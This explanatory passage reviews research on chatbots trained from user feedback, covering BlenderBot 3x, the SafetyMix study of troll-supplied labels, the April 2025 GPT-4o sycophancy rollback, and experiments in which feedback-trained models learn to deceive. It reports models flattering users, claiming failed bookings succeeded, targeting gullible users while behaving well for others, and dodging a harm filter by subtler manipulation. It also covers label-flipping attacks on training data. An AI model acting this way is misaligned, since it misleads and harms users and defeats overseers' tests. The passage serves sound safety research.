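Xu and colleagues next retrained the 175-billion-parameter version, using three rounds of feedback and the Cringe loss. The reward model and the updated safety classifier labelled the data. The researchers kept only labels in which the reward model had high confidence, and discarded approved replies from users who had written unsafe messages.

Here people judged the outcome, which avoids the problem of using a reward model to evaluate a chatbot it helped train. Paid raters considered 85.3% of the original model's replies good, rising to 88.7% after the first round, 90.9% after the second and 94.4% after the third. This is strong evidence that training on conversations from the demonstration improved the chatbot overall.

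The evidence about toxicity is thinner. Inappropriate replies fell from 1.3% to 0.4%, but the test used 213 conversations, with probably several hundred replies in total, so the difference may be only a handful of replies. More importantly, the researchers had chosen conversations that were safe up to that point, so this human evaluation included no hostile ones, although the paper says BlenderBot 3x gives safer responses in challenging situations. The paper also doesn't mention, in describing the full-size model's training, the canned replies that had worked so well on the small one.

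Meta also compared BlenderBot 3x with the original in the public demonstration, over 957 conversations in total. Thumbs-up votes rose from 2.12% to 3.47% of replies, and thumbs-down votes fell from 1.63% to 1.40%. Users flagged 0.07% of the new model's replies as inappropriate, down from 0.15%, but the difference is again probably only a few messages. Both models had the updated safety classifier, so this comparison doesn't measure any improvement from the classifier.

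### What became of BlenderBot

Meta had planned to keep collecting conversations, retraining the model and releasing new versions. BlenderBot 3x seems to have been the last public result. It is the newest BlenderBot on the project list of ParlAI, the software framework Meta's researchers used for dialogue research. According to a notice on ParlAI's *General Discussions* page, the owner archived the code repository on 3 November 2023, making it read-only.

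Other researchers could still use the conversations. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) tried to do without votes by inferring users' opinions of the bot's replies from how they responded. They trained one classifier to predict whether a user would answer at all, another to predict whether the answer would have at least 20 words, and others to predict its mood. They left the language model itself unchanged, but had the small BlenderBot 3 write 20 candidate replies to each message and used the one that a classifier scored highest.

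The choice of signal made a large difference to how often the chatbot's replies were controversial or unfriendly. GPT-3.5, which agreed with the researchers' judgements more than 90% of the time, rated 17% of the ordinary BlenderBot replies controversial and 9% unfriendly. When the classifier selected replies likely to get any answer, these figures rose to 24.5% and 12.5%. Pang and colleagues suggest that provoking people is one way to keep them talking. When the classifier selected replies likely to get a joyful answer of at least five words, the figures fell to 8.5% and 6%.

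Paid raters preferred the replies selected to draw long answers from users over the ordinary ones by 12 percentage points, the largest lead of any signal, even though GPT-3.5 judged 12.5% of the selected replies unfriendly. That is only about seven more unfriendly replies in 200 than among the ordinary ones, so the difference could be chance, but it fits the result from BlenderBot's votes that people's overall preference is a poor measure of safety.

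Selecting for joy may also have drawbacks. Pang and colleagues warn that a chatbot that gives fewer controversial replies may avoid serious subjects such as social injustice, and a user who wants to talk about something sad is unlikely to respond with joy, however good the chatbot's reply is.

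## SafetyMix: when hostile users supply the labels

The trolls who talked to BlenderBot 3 do not seem to have reversed their votes on a large scale, so we can't tell from its record how much damage that would have done. Some of the same Meta researchers simulated the problem in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022). In their test, SafetyMix, a classifier learns to tell safe messages from unsafe ones while some of the people who supply its labels try to mislead it. The classifier always trains on messages paired with labels, so this is supervised learning in the strict sense.

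### Helpers and trolls

The messages came from a collection of 30,000 that paid workers wrote, 10% of which were unsafe. Half of the collection is in standard language. For the other half, the workers tried to write messages that would be hard for a classifier to label, such as an insult without swear words.

Ju and colleagues assigned about ten messages to each invented user and then falsified some of the labels. In each run, they trained the classifier on 200 messages and used another 24 as a validation set to decide when to stop training and to choose settings. They kept these sets small because the task would otherwise have been too easy.

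The test set contained 900 safe and 100 unsafe messages, all correctly labelled and in standard language. The score weights the two kinds equally, so a classifier that labelled every message safe would have an error rate of 50% instead of 10%.

Half of the users were "helpers", who wrote in standard language and labelled everything correctly. The other half were trolls, of one type at a time:

- Standard trolls write like helpers but flip 80% of their labels, marking safe messages as unsafe and unsafe ones as safe.
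- Master trolls also flip 80% of their labels, but on the difficult messages.
- Lazy trolls choose 80% of their labels at random. Half of those happen to be right, so about 40% of a lazy troll's labels are false.
- Safe trolls mark everything as safe.
- Unsafe trolls mark everything as unsafe.
- Gaslight trolls submit only difficult unsafe messages and mark them all as safe.

### Filtering by example and by user

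Ju and colleagues tried several ways of cleaning the data without knowing who the trolls were. Per-example removal has four steps:

1. Divide the training messages into several parts. For each part, train a model on all the others.
2. Have each model predict the labels of the part it has not seen, and remove every example on which the model and the user disagree.
3. Train a model on the remaining examples and use it to clean the validation set in the same way.
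4. Train the final classifier on the cleaned data.

Per-user-and-example removal first discards everything from any user if more than a certain share of their labels differ from the models' predictions. It then removes individual doubtful examples from the remaining users.

Suppose a helper and a standard troll each submit ten labels. All of the helper's labels are correct, and eight of the troll's are false. The models from step 2 are right about 16 of the 20 messages. They get two of the helper's messages wrong, and two of the messages that the troll mislabelled.

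The models' predictions differ from two of the helper's labels, which are correct, and from six of the troll's, which are false. They match the troll's two other false labels. Per-example removal therefore keeps eight labels from the helper and four from the troll, and two of these 12 are false. Without a filter, eight of the 20 labels would be false.

If a further rule discards any user with more than 50% disagreement, the troll, at 60%, loses all ten labels. The helper, at 20%, loses only the two doubtful ones. The classifier then trains on eight labels, all correct.

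With a threshold of 70%, the troll would stay. A filter that judged only users would then keep all eight false labels, but the combined filter would still remove six of them individually. Using both steps helps because many trolls will fall just below any threshold.

### Error rates

The table gives the final classifier's error rate for each type of troll. "Perfect removal" means the researchers used their knowledge of the trolls to remove the bad data. The soft filter scores each example by combining that example's trustworthiness with the average trustworthiness of the same user's other examples.

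| Method | Helpers only | Standard | Master | Safe | Unsafe | Lazy | Gaslight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect removal | 4% | 8% | 5% | 6% | 5% | 6% | 5% |
| Ordinary training | 4% | 31% | 29% | 21% | 22% | 16% | 21% |
| Per-example removal | 5% | 19% | 18% | 20% | 21% | 8% | 31% |
| Per-user removal | 6% | 23% | 23% | 20% | 21% | 13% | 38% |
| Per-user-and-example removal | 5% | 12% | 11% | 10% | 10% | 8% | 28% |
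| Soft per-user filter | 4% | 15% | 14% | 17% | 21% | 9% | 30% |

With ordinary supervised training, standard trolls raised the error from 4% to 31%. The training method was the same in both cases, so the labels alone made the difference. This directly refutes the idea that labels protect a system no matter who supplies them.

The combined filter reduced the error to 12%, close to the 8% that perfect removal achieved with less data. When there were no trolls, the filter raised the error only from 4% to 5%. Ju and colleagues concluded that a filter should consider each user's whole record, because trolls tend to be repeat offenders.

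The filters work because the correct labels outnumber the false ones. If half the users flip 80% of their labels, 40% of all labels are false, and a model trained on them all still mostly learns to label correctly. When the researchers raised the share of flipped labels to 50%, ordinary training did no better than chance. Beyond that point, the models would presumably learn to label as the trolls do, and the filters would start to remove the helpers.

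### Why gaslight trolls defeated the filters

Against gaslight trolls, none of the methods did better than ordinary training. Every user-based filter did worse, with error rates between 28% and 38%, compared with 21% without a filter.

Ju and colleagues suggest that part of the problem was the combination of difficult messages and one-sided labels. The helpers wrote only in standard language, so the data contained no correctly labelled examples of veiled abuse. A model trained on many veiled insults marked safe, and none marked unsafe, will tend to classify them as safe.

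In the two-user example, suppose the troll submits ten veiled insults marked safe, and the models' predictions match nine of those labels. The helper submits five safe messages and five unsafe ones, all labelled correctly. Because the training data contains so much abuse marked safe, the models misclassify three of the helper's unsafe messages as safe. The helper's disagreement rate is then 30%, and the troll's is 10%. Per-example removal discards three correct labels and one false one, which raises the share of false labels from 50% to 56% and leaves the classifier with only two of its five correctly labelled examples of abuse.

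The paper's figures for per-example removal fit this explanation. The filter removed only 12% of the trolls' examples, and only 29% of the examples it removed were the trolls'. If trolls had supplied 100 of the 200 messages, it would have removed about 12 of theirs and 29 of the helpers'.

The explanation doesn't account for per-user removal, which had the highest error rate of all, 38%, even though it found 63% of the gaslight trolls' examples and removed none of the helpers'. Its training data should have been much cleaner than the unfiltered data. The trolls' labels in the validation set may have led to a poor choice of threshold or stopping point, but ordinary training used a validation set with such labels too. Ju and colleagues don't discuss this.

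Gaslight trolls are plausible. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) reproduces a real conversation in which a user gave a chatbot positive feedback for harmful replies it produced after a jailbreak. Harmful text with an approving label can therefore turn up in ordinary chat logs, though a single case doesn't show how common this is.

### Real messages from BlenderBot 3's users

Ju and colleagues also tested two of the filters on 527 messages that people had written to BlenderBot 3 in 81 conversations. Three paid raters judged by majority vote whether each message was a good response. The users had not labelled their own messages, so the researchers treated every message as marked safe, as a gaslight troll's would be.

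The filter that used a person's other messages found bad messages more accurately than the filter that looked at each message alone. But this was an easier problem than the gaslight setting in SafetyMix, because the filters relied on an existing safety classifier trained on other data. BlenderBot 3's trolls could not influence the model that classified their messages. The researchers also did not retrain a chatbot on the messages left after filtering.

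SafetyMix's error rates don't measure how often a chatbot behaves toxically either. Suppose a chatbot writes ten unsafe replies in 1,000, and a classifier decides which replies to block but is wrong about 31% of both the safe and the unsafe ones. About three unsafe replies would reach users, and the classifier would block 307 harmless ones. With an error rate of 12%, about one unsafe reply would reach users and the classifier would block 119 harmless ones. In this example, the trolls mainly make the chatbot less useful, because most of the classifier's errors are harmless replies that it blocks.

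If the developer used the same classifier to label training data, the classifier's mistakes could change what the chatbot writes. Users would then give the new chatbot new feedback, and the mistakes might grow or be corrected over several rounds. Ju and colleagues raise this question but did not study it.

### Several ratings for each message

In *Learning to love diligent trolls*, Ilagan (2023) proposed a method that can work even when most users are trolls. It comes from automated essay scoring, where several people grade each essay and some graders are stricter than others. The chatbot's developer would likewise have several users label each message.

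A statistical method called latent class analysis then sorts the messages into two groups, using only the pattern of labels. It estimates how often each user marks the messages in each group as safe, uses these estimates to reassign the messages, and repeats the two steps until the results stabilize. If two users nearly always give opposite labels, one of them is reliably wrong, but the method can't determine which. Ilagan resolves this by assuming that the larger group is the safe one.

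In his simulations, each of 200 messages received labels from five of 50 users. Trolls made up either 50% or 90% of the users, and helpers made mistakes 5% of the time. Some trolls flipped labels consistently, while others answered at random.

The method recovered the correct labels with high accuracy even when 90% of the users were trolls who flipped 95% of their labels. A majority vote would be right about 2% of the time in that case. Once the method has worked out that a troll's labels need reversing, a troll who is wrong 95% of the time is as informative as a user who is right 95% of the time.

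Random answers were harder to deal with than lies, so trolls who understood the method could do more harm by guessing. A troll who answers at random 95% of the time is right about 52.5% of the time, so reversing the labels doesn't help. When 90% of users behaved this way, the method was highly inaccurate and sometimes did worse than a majority vote.

The assumption that most messages are safe is reasonable for a decent chatbot's own replies, but Ilagan points out that it can fail in a small batch, in which case the method would reverse every label. The method also needs five times as many labels per user as the SafetyMix filters would, and it could raise privacy problems if people had to rate messages from other users' conversations. Ilagan did not have the computing resources to compare the method directly with those filters.

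His method might cope better with gaslight trolls, although he didn't test it on them. Helpers would rate some of the same veiled insults and supply the correct labels that SafetyMix lacked. The method would also leave out any user who marks everything as safe, because it can't use anyone who gives only one kind of label. If it had to leave out too many users, however, it would fail altogether.

### Votes on modern language models

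SafetyMix involved a small classifier, but large language models that learn from user feedback can be vulnerable too. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) at MIT found that one ordinary user's votes could lastingly change a model's behaviour for everyone. They used open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and a limited set of examples, none with toxic language. They could not test the private safeguards of commercial services.

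*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives a further, theoretical reason for concern. It analyses labellers who misreport their preferences to get the model they want, and proves that, in the worst case, one such labeller can make the result of an existing RLHF method almost arbitrarily bad. But any method that gives nobody a reason to lie also has a poor worst case, in which the result for k labellers serves the group at least k times worse than the best possible model.

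Their compromise is based on the median, the middle value, because one extreme report barely moves it. Suppose four labellers score one quality of a reply as 2, 3, 3 and 4, and a fifth claims it is 100. The average is 22.4, but the median is still 3. The method greatly reduces the incentive to lie but doesn't remove it, and its guarantees depend on simplifying assumptions about people's preferences and on having enough data from each labeller. The median also offers no protection if most labellers lie together.

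### Recent defences and their costs

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, avoid having to identify trolls. Some of the preference pairs used in DPO would do more damage than others if their labels were flipped. In the simplified models the researchers analysed, the possible damage depends on how different the two replies are. Flipping the label doesn't change this difference, so a troll can't hide a dangerous pair that way.

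The developer estimates the largest number of labels that trolls might have flipped and removes that many of the most dangerous pairs. A gentler version reduces the weight of those pairs instead of removing them. The theory gives an upper bound on how far the remaining false labels can push the model, whichever labels the trolls flipped.

The method also removes honest labels, and the pairs with the greatest differences may include the clearest comparisons between a polite reply and an abusive one. If 40% of the labels might be false, as in SafetyMix, the developer would have to discard 40% of the data, and the theoretical limit would be much looser. Yang and colleagues have run only preliminary tests on models more complex than those their theory covers.

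Another defence estimates each labeller's reliability, much as Ilagan's method does. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, infer the preference behind several people's conflicting labels and give more weight to pairs on which reliable labellers agree. On a benchmark of difficult requests, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 won 43.7% of comparisons with ordinary DPO and 46.6% with the new method.

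These experiments were about helpfulness, and the labellers were not deliberate trolls. Huang and colleagues also found that people who had labelled very few examples could get unreliably low scores. This would be a serious problem for a public chatbot like BlenderBot 3, whose users seldom voted.

Discarding unreliable labellers can also change what counts as harmful. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, removed the most inconsistent labellers from existing data and found that the majority verdict on harm changed for 18.6% of prompts. Some of the old verdicts may have been noise, but a developer who filters labellers this way is still making a decision about harm as well as data quality.

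Filters based on consensus can also fail abruptly. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, simulated the system the social network X uses to choose fact-checking notes by users' ratings. The system removes raters who often disagree with its final decisions. When about 12% of raters consistently marked down helpful notes, they shifted the consensus so far that the filter no longer detected them, and the system published no helpful notes.

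SafetyMix's combined filter did well against most trolls even when their share was much higher, at 50%. One likely reason is that its models use the text of the messages, whereas the Community Notes algorithm uses only the ratings. The 12% figure therefore can't be used to estimate the limit for a chatbot. But both filters are vulnerable because trolls can influence the standard used to judge them.

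A developer can avoid this by testing labellers on questions whose answers it already knows. Ju and colleagues tested the paid raters who judged BlenderBot 3's conversations this way, and discarded the work of anyone who failed. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) points out that preference data often have no agreed right answer. Obvious cases of abuse do have one, but a patient troll could label those correctly and lie about the subtle ones.

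Meta later gave the public's votes a smaller role. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company improved the chatbot characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger over 15 versions of the model. Meta relied mainly on the preferences of trained annotators, because data from users remained noisy even after extensive filtering. It also trained a model to predict which replies would get a thumbs-up, but in the end used it only to help select replies for the training data.

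## GPT-4o in April 2025: training on what users approve of

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that it had trained using a new signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. It began to withdraw the update on 28 April because the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI did not blame trolls for this, and if most voters sincerely liked the replies they approved of, a filter like those in SafetyMix would have found few false labels to remove.

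The model showed sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. OpenAI explained the failure in a short post on 29 April and a longer one on 2 May. The posts also show how a large company trains and checks an assistant that learns from feedback.

### How OpenAI updates ChatGPT

OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in the model's first year. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company builds each update from a pre-trained model, which it fine-tunes on ideal replies written by people or existing models. It then applies reinforcement learning with several reward signals, whereas InstructGPT used a single reward model.

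OpenAI trained GPT-4o using combined signals about whether a reply was correct, helpful, safe, popular with users and consistent with the Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave. Users' votes affect training through one of these signals, so clicking thumbs-up does not change the model immediately. OpenAI has not explained how it turns votes into scores, but it presumably trains a reward model to predict the votes, as Meta did for BlenderBot 3.

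Staff test many small changes separately and then combine them in one candidate model. Before release, the candidate goes through several checks:

- In offline evaluations, it answers fixed sets of prompts that test mathematics, coding, conversation and personality.
- Experts inside the company talk to it at length, which OpenAI calls "vibe checks".
- Safety evaluations mostly test whether a malicious user could get it to do direct harm. They also cover questions about suicide and health.
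- In an A/B test, a small number of users receive the new version, and OpenAI compares their votes, preferences and usage with those of people who have the old one.

A chatbot that learns live from messages would skip most of these steps. The last column of the table describes a simple example, which may or may not resemble Tay.

| Step | OpenAI's updates to GPT-4o | A chatbot that learns live from messages |
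|---|---|---|
| Text to learn | Ideal replies, then the model's own high-scoring replies | Users' messages |
| What counts as good | Several reward signals, one of them based on votes | Anything a user writes |
| When the model changes | Between versions | During conversations |
| Who tries a change first | Staff, then a small group of users | Whoever writes next |
| Decision to release | People can hold a version back | Every change takes effect at once |
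| Repair | Restore the previous version | Restore a copy from before the abuse, if the developer kept one |

OpenAI therefore had almost everything that Tay's critics recommended: labelled examples, human testers and updates in batches. It also had far more experience with public chatbots than Microsoft had in 2016.

### Warnings from testers

The offline evaluations of the April update generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. But some expert testers told OpenAI that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and others were more concerned about its changed tone and style. None explicitly reported sycophancy.

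OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time but had no test for it in its release process. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that testers had been told to focus on tone and style. OpenAI's own account does not mention such an instruction.

OpenAI had to choose between its testers' impressions and its measurements, and it launched the update because users had responded well. It later called this "the wrong call". The A/B test was a weak check on this update because OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' votes and then used votes to judge whether the training had worked. A model that has learned to win approval by flattery will do well in such a test.

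By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Batch training made this repair fairly simple, since the earlier model still existed. But batch training had not stopped OpenAI from releasing a faulty model to a service that 500 million people used each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

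### What OpenAI blamed

In that first post, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and paid too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. In its second explanation, OpenAI said the update had combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory of past conversations and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but together they may have made the model sycophantic.

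OpenAI believed that the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It said user votes were often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But votes can also favour agreeable replies, and OpenAI thought they had probably amplified the sycophancy. It also found that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

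An invented example shows how changes that pass separate tests can fail when combined. Suppose a user plans to put his savings into a friend's restaurant, and the model writes one frank reply and one flattering reply. The frank reply scores 3 points higher on the primary reward signal, and the flattering reply scores 5 points higher on a new signal based on votes. If the new signal gets 20% of the weight, the frank reply still leads by 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 5 = 1.4 points.

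Now suppose another team adds a second signal with the same weight and preference. Tested alone, it also leaves the frank reply 1.4 points ahead. With both signals, the difference is 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 5 = −0.2, so training begins to favour flattery.

OpenAI did not publish its real weights, and it called its explanation an early assessment. To find out how much the votes contributed, it would have to train the same update without the vote signal and compare the two models. The incident is good evidence that a developer can miss sycophancy, but weaker evidence that votes caused it, because OpenAI has not published such a comparison.

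### Why honest votes can reward harm

A vote records what a user thinks of a reply at the time. The man with the savings knows immediately whether he enjoyed the answer, but he may not know whether the restaurant was a good investment until a year later, after his thumbs-up has become training data.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had warned about this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, several months before the GPT-4o update. They pointed out that, besides being short-sighted, users may like to have their opinions confirmed and often can't see what a chatbot has done. If it claims to have booked a flight, a user may approve of the reply before discovering that there is no ticket. Training makes approved replies more likely, whatever the reason for the approval.

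How strongly people prefer agreement is disputed. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three collections of human preferences. In Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on pairs of replies, the preferred reply was more agreeable in 28.4% of cases, less agreeable in 19.8%, and equally agreeable in the rest. The gap between the first two figures was 8.6 percentage points, compared with 10.6 in HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic, and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, which samples people in five countries.

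Much of this preference was reasonable, because people liked agreement with true claims. But when users made invalid claims about morality or personal relationships, the gap in Chatbot Arena rose to 23.4 points. In Community Alignment, people slightly preferred the less agreeable replies to such claims. Bhattacharjee and colleagues concluded that the preference depends on who votes, on what, and under which instructions. ChatGPT's votes probably resemble Chatbot Arena's most closely, since both come from ordinary users who rate replies to their own questions.

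Even a modest preference can have a large effect if training optimises for it strongly enough. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) treats optimisation strength as an adjustable setting. Higher values move the model further towards high-scoring replies and away from its original behaviour.

In the standard mathematical model of this process, training multiplies the odds that the model gives an agreeable reply by a factor equal to the odds that voters prefer that reply, raised to the power of this setting. When replies in Chatbot Arena differed in agreeableness, voters chose the more agreeable one about 59% of the time, which corresponds to odds of 1.43 to 1. A model that originally gives the agreeable reply 20% of the time would give it 26% of the time at a setting of 1, 60% at 5 and 90% at 10. The calculation assumes that no other reward signal counteracts this effect and that agreement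 is equally popular on every question. Still, it shows how a slight bias in the votes can become a strong one in the finished model.

Sycophancy can also come from pre-training, before any training on votes. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models at different stages of training, each with about 7 or 8 billion parameters. When a prompt contained a wrong claim, even models with only pre-training moved towards it, and they moved further when the claim was attributed to a professor than to an unreliable source.

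When a user merely objected to a correct answer, the pre-trained models mostly kept to it, but every version with further training gave it up more often, including versions that had only had supervised fine-tuning on written answers. Removing votes from an assistant's training would therefore not guarantee that it is honest.

### Sycophancy and toxic language

Sycophancy differs from the toxic behaviour of Tay and Lee Luda. Bhattacharjee and colleagues define it as approval of a claim, preference or self-assessment when the situation calls for correction or resistance. A reader can often recognise insulting, hateful, sexually harassing or threatening language from the reply alone, but to recognise sycophancy, the reader has to know what the user claimed and whether it deserved agreement. For example, "You should trust your instincts" may be good advice for a nervous job applicant but is dangerous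 for someone who has decided to stop taking insulin.

A safety classifier that looks for abuse would pass both replies. A model can also become less sycophantic while getting worse at handling hateful content. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the fast version of GPT-5, the successor to GPT-4o, was much less sycophantic than GPT-4o but significantly worse on difficult prompts about hateful threats.

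Sycophancy and toxicity overlap when a user wants abusive text. If someone writes that immigrants are ruining the country, a sycophantic model may agree and produce hateful text. OpenAI said the April model fuelled users' anger, which suggests how this could happen. But the company did not report a rise in hate speech, so the GPT-4o incident provides little evidence about whether training on votes makes a chatbot toxic in the narrow sense.

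### Training on simulated approval

To find out how far training on approval can go, Williams and colleagues used simulated users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model from Meta that already had safety training, and created four settings:

- In therapy conversations, users describe a temptation, such as drugs or violence, and like replies that encourage them.
- In booking conversations, users want a flight or something similar. The booking tool fails, but users can't see this and tend to give bad ratings if the chatbot mentions an error.
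- In advice conversations, users wonder whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. Those who try it have a good experience and rate the rest of the conversation more highly.
- In political conversations, users ask questions that reveal their opinions and like replies that agree.

Other language models played the users and rated the chatbot. In each round, the researchers collected conversations with the latest version, labelled the best-rated ones good and the worst-rated ones bad, and retrained the model. They used KTO, a method that can learn from votes on single replies instead of comparisons between two. This was batch training on labelled examples, much like Meta's training of BlenderBot 3.

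Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in all four settings. The chatbot encouraged drug use, theft and violence, and offered practical advice. It told customers that failed bookings had succeeded. In the advice conversations, it left out the disadvantages of harmful choices, and in the political ones it agreed with extreme views. Williams and colleagues found similar effects in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

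The result was more worrying in a version of the therapy setting where most users gave sensible feedback and only 2% rewarded harmful encouragement. The descriptions of these few users suggested that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage their harmful wishes while giving everybody else appropriate advice. In one demonstration, it responded differently to two users who had almost identical stories but different personalities. The effect also appeared when the descriptions did not call anyone gullible.

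Such a model is hard to catch by sampling. If it misbehaves only with 2% of users, a tester who reads 50 random conversations has a 36% chance of seeing no vulnerable user. An A/B test that averages everyone's votes would do no better, because vulnerable users and other users are both satisfied.

### Safety data and filters

Williams and colleagues then tried to prevent the damage by mixing general safety examples into the training. The harmful behaviour hardly declined, even when these examples made up as much as 75% of the data. Meta had done much better with the small BlenderBot 3 by adding safe replies to hostile messages, possibly because its examples showed the model what to write in the conversations where it had failed, whereas Williams and colleagues' general safety data did not cover the situations in which their users rewarded harm.

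In a second approach, the researchers used GPT-4o-mini to filter out harmful conversations before training. They tried several versions, including one that rated harm on a five-point scale and one that used the rejected replies as bad examples. Filtering often helped, but no version was consistently the best.

The failures had different causes. In the therapy and political settings, the filter removed most of the plainly harmful replies, but the model learned to be harmful from the borderline ones it let through. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from lying that bookings had succeeded. The model then learned to talk users out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. This also avoided bad ratings and was harder for the filter to detect.

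Standard tests often missed the changes. Even when every user rewarded harm, the trained models often scored about the same as the original on two tests of sycophancy and on RealToxicityPrompts. When only 2% of users rewarded harm in the therapy setting, the differences in scores disappeared. Adding safety data improved some scores without making the therapy chatbot safer, so a developer who relied on those scores would have wrongly thought the added data had worked.

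When the researchers let a model write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, so reading a model's reasoning may not expose the problem either.

An obvious weakness of the study is that its authors designed users who would reward harm. They acknowledge that the advice setting is unrealistic, and they did not test real people. The experiments are strong evidence that a model can exploit such feedback if it exists, but they don't show how often ChatGPT's users give it. Even if few users do, the 2% result is a reason for concern, since 2% of 500 million weekly users is 10 million people.

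### Competing for customers, voters and readers

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied what happens when models learn to win over an audience. Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote sales pitches for electronic products, campaign messages for political candidates and social media posts about news articles. For each task, the researchers used 1,024 real products, candidates or articles for training and another 1,024 for testing. They instructed the models to be truthful.

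A model wrote two messages about the same subject, and 20 simulated people, played by GPT-4o-mini with different biographies, chose between them. El and Zou used two training methods:

- Rejection fine-tuning trains the model on the message that most of the audience preferred, along with the reasoning that led to it, and discards the other message.
- Text feedback does the same, but also trains the model to predict what the members of the audience thought about both messages.

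Rejection fine-tuning uses the ordinary supervised learning loss. In the weighted formula, the winning message has a weight of 1 and the losing message has a weight of 0. The audience had no reason to lie.

The trained models became slightly more persuasive. With text feedback, Qwen won 50.5% of its contests against its original version in sales, 53.0% in elections and 57.5% on social media. Llama won 55.9%, 54.9% and 52.4%. To check that the gain was real, El and Zou asked people to compare product descriptions from the trained and original versions of Llama. People preferred the trained model's description in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%).

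GPT-4o then checked the messages for harmful content. The table gives the percentage it flagged before training, after rejection fine-tuning (RFT) and after text feedback (TFB).

| Content | Qwen before | Qwen, RFT | Qwen, TFB | Llama before | Llama, RFT | Llama, TFB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading sales pitches | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Populist campaign messages | 26.7 | 30.0 | 29.9 | 23.0 | 24.5 | 25.0 |
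| Disinformation in campaign messages | 5.7 | 7.0 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Posts that encourage unsafe behaviour | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.7 | 4.0 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 6.6 | 5.5 |

Nine of the ten combinations of model and content got worse. One sales pitch added a silicone case that was not in the product description, and one post raised a bombing's death toll from 78 to 80. The simulated audience saw only the messages, so it could not punish an invention that made a message more attractive. El and Zou suggest that real people might punish such inventions if they knew the facts. This path to harm is more direct than the emergent misalignment in the insecure-code experiments, because the false statements may themselves help to win the contest.

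The paper's most quoted figures sound more dramatic than the results in its table. The 188.6% rise in disinformation is an increase from about 17 to 49 of Qwen's 1,024 posts. That is still substantial, but the 57.1% rise in Qwen's misleading sales pitches is only about five more pitches. The abstract also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these results come from training Llama in two different ways. Rejection fine-tuning produced the 6.3% gain, with a rise in deceptive marketing of only 5.7%, while text feedback produced the 14.0% rise.

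Persuasion and harm did not always increase together. Qwen hardly became better at selling, yet its pitches became more misleading. Llama's posts became more popular but contained less disinformation. It is also debatable whether populism counts as a harm, since El and Zou concede that it can reflect genuine public sentiment.

Results were more mixed when El and Zou described the simulated people by age, income and other demographic facts instead of by biography. Misleading pitches still rose by an average of 18.0% and populism by 19.3%, but disinformation in campaign messages did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell by 5.7%. The experiment is good evidence that competition for approval can reward deception, but the size of the effect depends on the audience. The test with real people supports only the gain in persuasion, because it did not measure whether they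 rewarded false statements.

### Rewarding honesty as well as approval

Developers can still use feedback from their users. If one reward signal favours flattery, they can add another that penalises it, and they can test for sycophancy before release. OpenAI did both with GPT-5, which it released in August 2025. It had the model respond to conversations like those on ChatGPT, scored the replies for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward signal in training.

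On a fixed set of test messages, the most recent version of GPT-4o had a sycophancy score of 0.145. The fast version of GPT-5 scored 0.052 and the slower reasoning version scored 0.040. In early A/B tests on real conversations, OpenAI found that the fast version was 69% less sycophantic with free users and 75% less with paying users. These are large improvements, and the real conversations are better evidence than the fixed test because a developer can train a model to do well on a fixed test.

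However, these figures come from OpenAI, which did not explain whether the grader that measured the improvement was independent of the one that supplied the reward. If the same grader did both, the model may have learned to avoid only what that grader detects. The comparison also omits the version that OpenAI withdrew in April, so the card does not show whether the new test would have stopped its release.

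*GPT-5s Are Alive*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raises a related objection. It accepts that subtler sycophancy is a large improvement on the obvious kind in the short term, but argues that training against noticeable sycophancy may teach a model to flatter people in ways they don't notice, which would be more dangerous. Williams and colleagues' booking chatbot, which stopped lying and began discouraging customers instead, shows that a model can respond to a filter in this way, but there is no comparable evidence that GPT-5 did.

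### OpenAI's promises and later record

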